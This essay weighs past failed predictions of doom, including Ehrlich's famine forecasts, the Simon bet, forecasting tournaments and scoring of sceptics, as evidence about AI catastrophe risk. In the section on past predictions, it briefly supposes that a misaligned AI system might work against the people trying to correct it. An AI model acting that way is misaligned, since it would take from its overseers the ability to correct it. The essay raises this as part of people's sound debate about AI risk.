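The alarm also did harm. Ehrlich supported ending food aid to countries he considered hopeless, such as India, and wanted the Indian government to sterilise men who already had several children. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) recounts that India's government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes making ration cards conditional on sterilisation. It is unclear how much the book contributed to that decision. But India went on to feed twice as many people, and to feed them better than before. This history is a reason to doubt that overstating a danger is always safer.

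People still argue about Ehrlich's book. He died in March 2026, and in November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

### The bet on metals

A bet that Ehrlich lost is much weaker evidence against him than the famine figures, though his critics often cite it. The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making raw materials more plentiful. He invited pessimists to pick any material and any future date, and offered to bet that the price would not rise. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. By 1990 the combined price of the five metals had fallen by 36% after inflation, according to *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020), and Ehrlich paid Simon.

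Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. The period he bet on was one of his fifteen worst. With 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5% of the time.

These percentages are less firm than they sound, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years and the data contain only about ten separate decades. In an earlier analysis of those decades, cited by Kiel and colleagues, Simon would have won five by large margins and would also have won a bet on the whole century. So the bet was close to a coin toss, and either man could have found support in a century of data.

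Metal prices also depend on much besides scarcity, including recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in mining countries, as Kiel and colleagues mention. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, so they may not show whether resources as a whole are running short.

Likelihood ratios let us compare the bet with the famine figures. Suppose metal prices had a 70% chance of rising if Ehrlich was right about a coming catastrophe, and a 60% chance if he was wrong. The fall in prices then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, and someone who was 50% confident that he was right should drop to 43%. Now suppose a decade with few famine deaths had a 2% chance if Ehrlich was right and a 95% chance if he was wrong. That ratio is 0.02/0.95, or about 0.02, and the same person should drop from 50% to 2%.

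The environmental writer Donella Meadows describes another bet from the same year. The climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, when 1990 set a temperature record by all three measures they had chosen. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that the result did not change his opinion. One environmental pessimist had lost a bet and another had won one within months, so anyone making a general point about pessimists could cite whichever result supported it.

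Before betting on a stand-in for the real question, both sides should say how likely each result is under their own view. If their answers are nearly the same, the bet won't settle their disagreement. A bet on AI companies' revenue would have this problem, since someone who expects AI to be safe and someone who expects it to be catastrophic can both expect it to sell well. One thing Simon got right was letting Ehrlich choose the materials and the date, which left Ehrlich little room to complain about the test.

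### Past predictions of doom

Ehrlich is one of many people who have predicted catastrophe. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, describes a century of popular fears that technology was about to destroy civilisation, beginning after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly by air power. Later generations feared nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming, and people now fear AI.

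Landau-Taylor sees the same sequence each time. Careful thinkers describe something that really would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then sketch how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, as they openly admit. Campaigners, journalists and novelists repeat the sketch without the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anybody having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is always to infer that the catastrophe will happen soon because it is possible.

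If our culture has a steady appetite for stories of technological apocalypse, people will be alarmed about something whether or not anything is wrong. That would make the alarm of many people, including respected experts, weaker evidence of danger. This is a better argument than the crude one that this prediction of doom will fail because every earlier one has. Landau-Taylor doesn't make the crude argument, and accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

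Suppose a fear like this becomes widespread 80% of the time when the danger is real and near, and 60% of the time when it isn't. Widespread fear is then only 1.33 times as likely when the danger is real and near, so it should raise a 10% estimate only to 13%. In a calmer society, where the 60% figure was 10%, the same alarm would raise the estimate to 47%. Someone who worries about AI mainly because many clever people do should take this seriously, but it doesn't apply to someone who has examined the arguments and experiments for themselves.

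The list is also less uniform than it looks:

| Fear | What happened | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Modern weapons would destroy civilisation in the next war | The war came and killed about 7% of Europeans, and civilisation survived | The forecast of harm, which was too high |
| Nuclear war would end civilisation | There has been no nuclear war | Nothing about the effects of one |
| Population growth would cause mass famine | Population grew and famine deaths fell | The forecast of harm, which failed |
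| Industry would run out of raw materials | Food, metals and fuels became more abundant | The forecast of shortage, which has failed so far |
| Pollution would poison the world | Rich countries made industry clean up, mostly in the 1970s | Little, because people acted |
| Warming would make the planet uninhabitable | Warming continues | Nothing final yet |

Only three of the six are fair tests of whether the predicted harm follows, and one of those, Baldwin's speech, came before the deadliest war in history. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, but anyone who dismissed his speech as one more prophecy of doom would have been badly prepared for 1939. Landau-Taylor replies that the Thirty Years' War killed about the same share of Europe's population with pikes and muskets. That is a good answer to the claim that new weapons had made civilisation fragile, but it would have been little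 help to anyone deciding whether to build air-raid shelters.

People who worry about AI often reply to the argument from past failures that critics choose their list of failed predictions after the fact, and this is largely true. Landau-Taylor includes only fears that became popular, which leaves out engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines. The list could also include peak oil and Y2K, or warnings of smaller disasters that came true. A worried person could choose a different reference class, such as what happened to other human species after ours spread, and get a frightening answer. Nobody has shown which class AI belongs to, so no single base rate deserves much confidence.

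They also say that if one of the predictions had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so the record was bound to consist of failures. But our survival is still evidence because, as Thomas argued about natural disasters, we could easily not have been here. If the three tested dangers had each had a 50% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all three would have been 12.5%. If each had a 5% chance, it would have been 86%. The record therefore counts against people who gave high odds, but barely against those who gave low ones. The reply also doesn't apply to the predicted famines, which would have killed hundreds of millions of people but left billions alive to record them.

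The most important reply is that each danger worked in its own way. Better wheat saved India from famine, but that is no evidence about whether an AI system will have harmless aims. A misaligned system might also work against the people trying to correct it, which a food shortage could not do. Sceptics can answer that in each case people could describe the danger in detail but not the responses, many of which nobody had thought of yet. Like Ehrlich, anyone who lists the ways AI could go wrong should assume that they have missed some of the responses. How much those responses would help depends on whether people will have time to respond, which is one of the points the two sides disagree about.

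### How far a base rate should move an estimate

We can put a rough number on what the list is worth. Let m be someone's starting estimate of the chance of disaster, and treat it as though it came from studying w earlier cases. After n relevant false alarms:

new estimate = m × w / (w + n)

A large w means that the estimate comes from detailed evidence about AI, and a small w that it is little more than a first impression. For someone who starts at 20%:

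| How many cases the estimate is worth | After 3 false alarms | After 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 18.9% | 17.9% |

The list should matter a lot to someone who has just heard the risk argument and little to someone who has studied it for years. It never brings the estimate to zero, so nobody can conclude from it that "this one will fail too." The estimate also depends on the choice of class. If a critic stretched the list to twelve cases, the estimate for the person in the middle row would drop to 9.1%, although nothing about AI had changed.

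People can easily lower their estimates too far by counting the same false alarms twice. Many who put the risk at 20% would have said 40% if they had never heard of Ehrlich, and they shouldn't lower their estimate again each time somebody mentions him.

### Who has been right about AI

Instead of comparing AI with other dangers, we can look at how well people have predicted AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers answered 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off:

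| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

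A reasonable combined ratio for the four results is two or three to one in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the separate ratios gives about 65 to 1, which is far too strong because all four results depended on language models improving quickly. These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

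The forecasters' individual predictions were no more accurate than simply predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Always predicting no change works well on such questions until one of those events happens, so its success is no reason to rely on it for catastrophes.

People who were already worried about AI were better at forecasting its capabilities. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction.

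| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
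| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, missed the others by between 7 and 20 points, and were far off on both questions about the wider world. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological and chemical danger from its models to "high", which it did. That rating reflects what OpenAI thinks its models could help someone do, and none of the results in the survey measured how many people had been hurt.

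The error about public concern affects the risk argument. In the institute's 2023 study, some worried participants lowered their risk estimates because the public and policymakers had begun to pay attention. Anyone who was counting on that attention to keep growing should have become slightly more worried by the end of 2025, even though no harm had occurred.

By October 2026 the pattern was clearer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only AI company leaders had mostly overestimated it. By Todd's rule of thumb, what these leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. Nobody has tested the rule on longer forecasts, but if it held for Anthropic's March 2025 expectation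 of powerful AI in about two years, that AI would arrive between 2027 and 2031.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had argued early in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

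Todd chose which forecasts to review and had a reputation at stake, though Todd openly admits to having made some wrong forecasts. The review also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, which sceptics can count in their favour.

### Scoring a sceptic

Ed Zitron, a writer who has argued for years that AI is a failing business, is probably the most cited AI sceptic. To avoid judging Zitron only by his worst moments, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of his predictions that favoured neither hits nor misses, then read the posts behind them. He concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". In late 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Zitron also wrote that Google's chief executive should lose his job for forecasting that its Gemini assistant would reach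 500 million users, but it went on to reach 750 million.

Luu left out predictions that were almost certain to come true. For example, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Critics on Reddit had counted this as a miss, which Luu considered unfair. But Zitron deserved little credit for it either, since a company that spends more than it earns has few other choices.

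The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, shows why safe predictions must be excluded from a forecaster's record. It squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who is 99% sure and wrong scores 0.98, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If somebody makes four bold predictions at 99% and all four fail, their average is 0.98. If the same person adds 96 safe predictions at 99% and all of them come true, the average drops to 0.04, which looks excellent.

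Zitron rarely gives probabilities, so Luu inferred them from his tone, some of which a reader could reasonably discount as showmanship. Luu also used a chatbot to choose the predictions instead of sampling them at random, and expects the post to contain errors. Still, the misses are large and all in one direction.

Optimists also do poorly on this test. Luu had earlier checked predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, and found that 7% had come true. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected unlimited lifespans by 2011. Yudkowsky, who worries about AI risk, has been criticized for his record too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his career as a series of dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs about technology. Because the essay deliberately focuses on the negative side of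 his record, it is a reason for caution about his confidence but can't be used to compare his accuracy with anyone else's.

Zitron's errors add little support to the risk argument. He predicted that AI would stop improving and that AI companies would fail, and someone can be wrong about both without being wrong about whether AI is dangerous.

### From capability to catastrophe

An estimate of catastrophe has two parts:

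chance of catastrophe = chance of the capability × chance of catastrophe given the capability

A good record on benchmarks is evidence only about the first part. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2040, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall estimate is 0.1%. A worried expert says 90% and 22%, which makes about 20%. If the superforecaster now accepts that AI is moving much faster than expected and raises the 10% to 80%, the overall estimate should rise eightfold, to 0.8%. The worried expert's figure is still 25 times as high, mostly because the two disagree about the chance of catastrophe if AI does surpass people, and benchmark scores can't resolve that disagreement.

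The correction matters even less for dates further away. In the 2023 study, both camps already thought AI would very probably surpass people by 2100, so faster progress mostly changes when they expect any danger to arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-run risk. This is limited evidence, because the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and such a small difference in accuracy can't explain much. Most of the questions also weren't about AI. The result so far favours neither the more worried nor the less worried forecasters, and skill at short-range forecasting may still be useful for judging catastrophes.

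We also can't judge the catastrophe forecasts themselves by their scores, because nearly everybody scores well in quiet years. After ten of them, someone who gave a 2% chance of catastrophe every year has an average Brier score of 0.0004, and someone who said 0.01% has an even lower one. Both scores are almost perfect, although one person thinks the danger is 200 times greater than the other does. Ten quiet years are only slightly less likely under the higher forecast than under the lower one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.82.

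Some of a forecaster's record is still relevant to judging their views on risk. If a sceptic expected slow progress and thought AI harmless for the same reason, the early mathematical proofs count against both beliefs. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, so anyone who was relying on safeguards that take years to build should raise the second part of their estimate. And a forecaster who publishes misses as readily as hits, as Todd did, has earned some trust on questions that nobody can score yet.

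More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view by nine to one, but it would again be evidence about capability. To learn who is good at predicting damage, we would need many people to forecast outcomes such as losses to AI-assisted fraud or the number of hospitals that cyberattacks shut down, and someone to record the actual figures. Epoch AI suspects that its forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had so little data.
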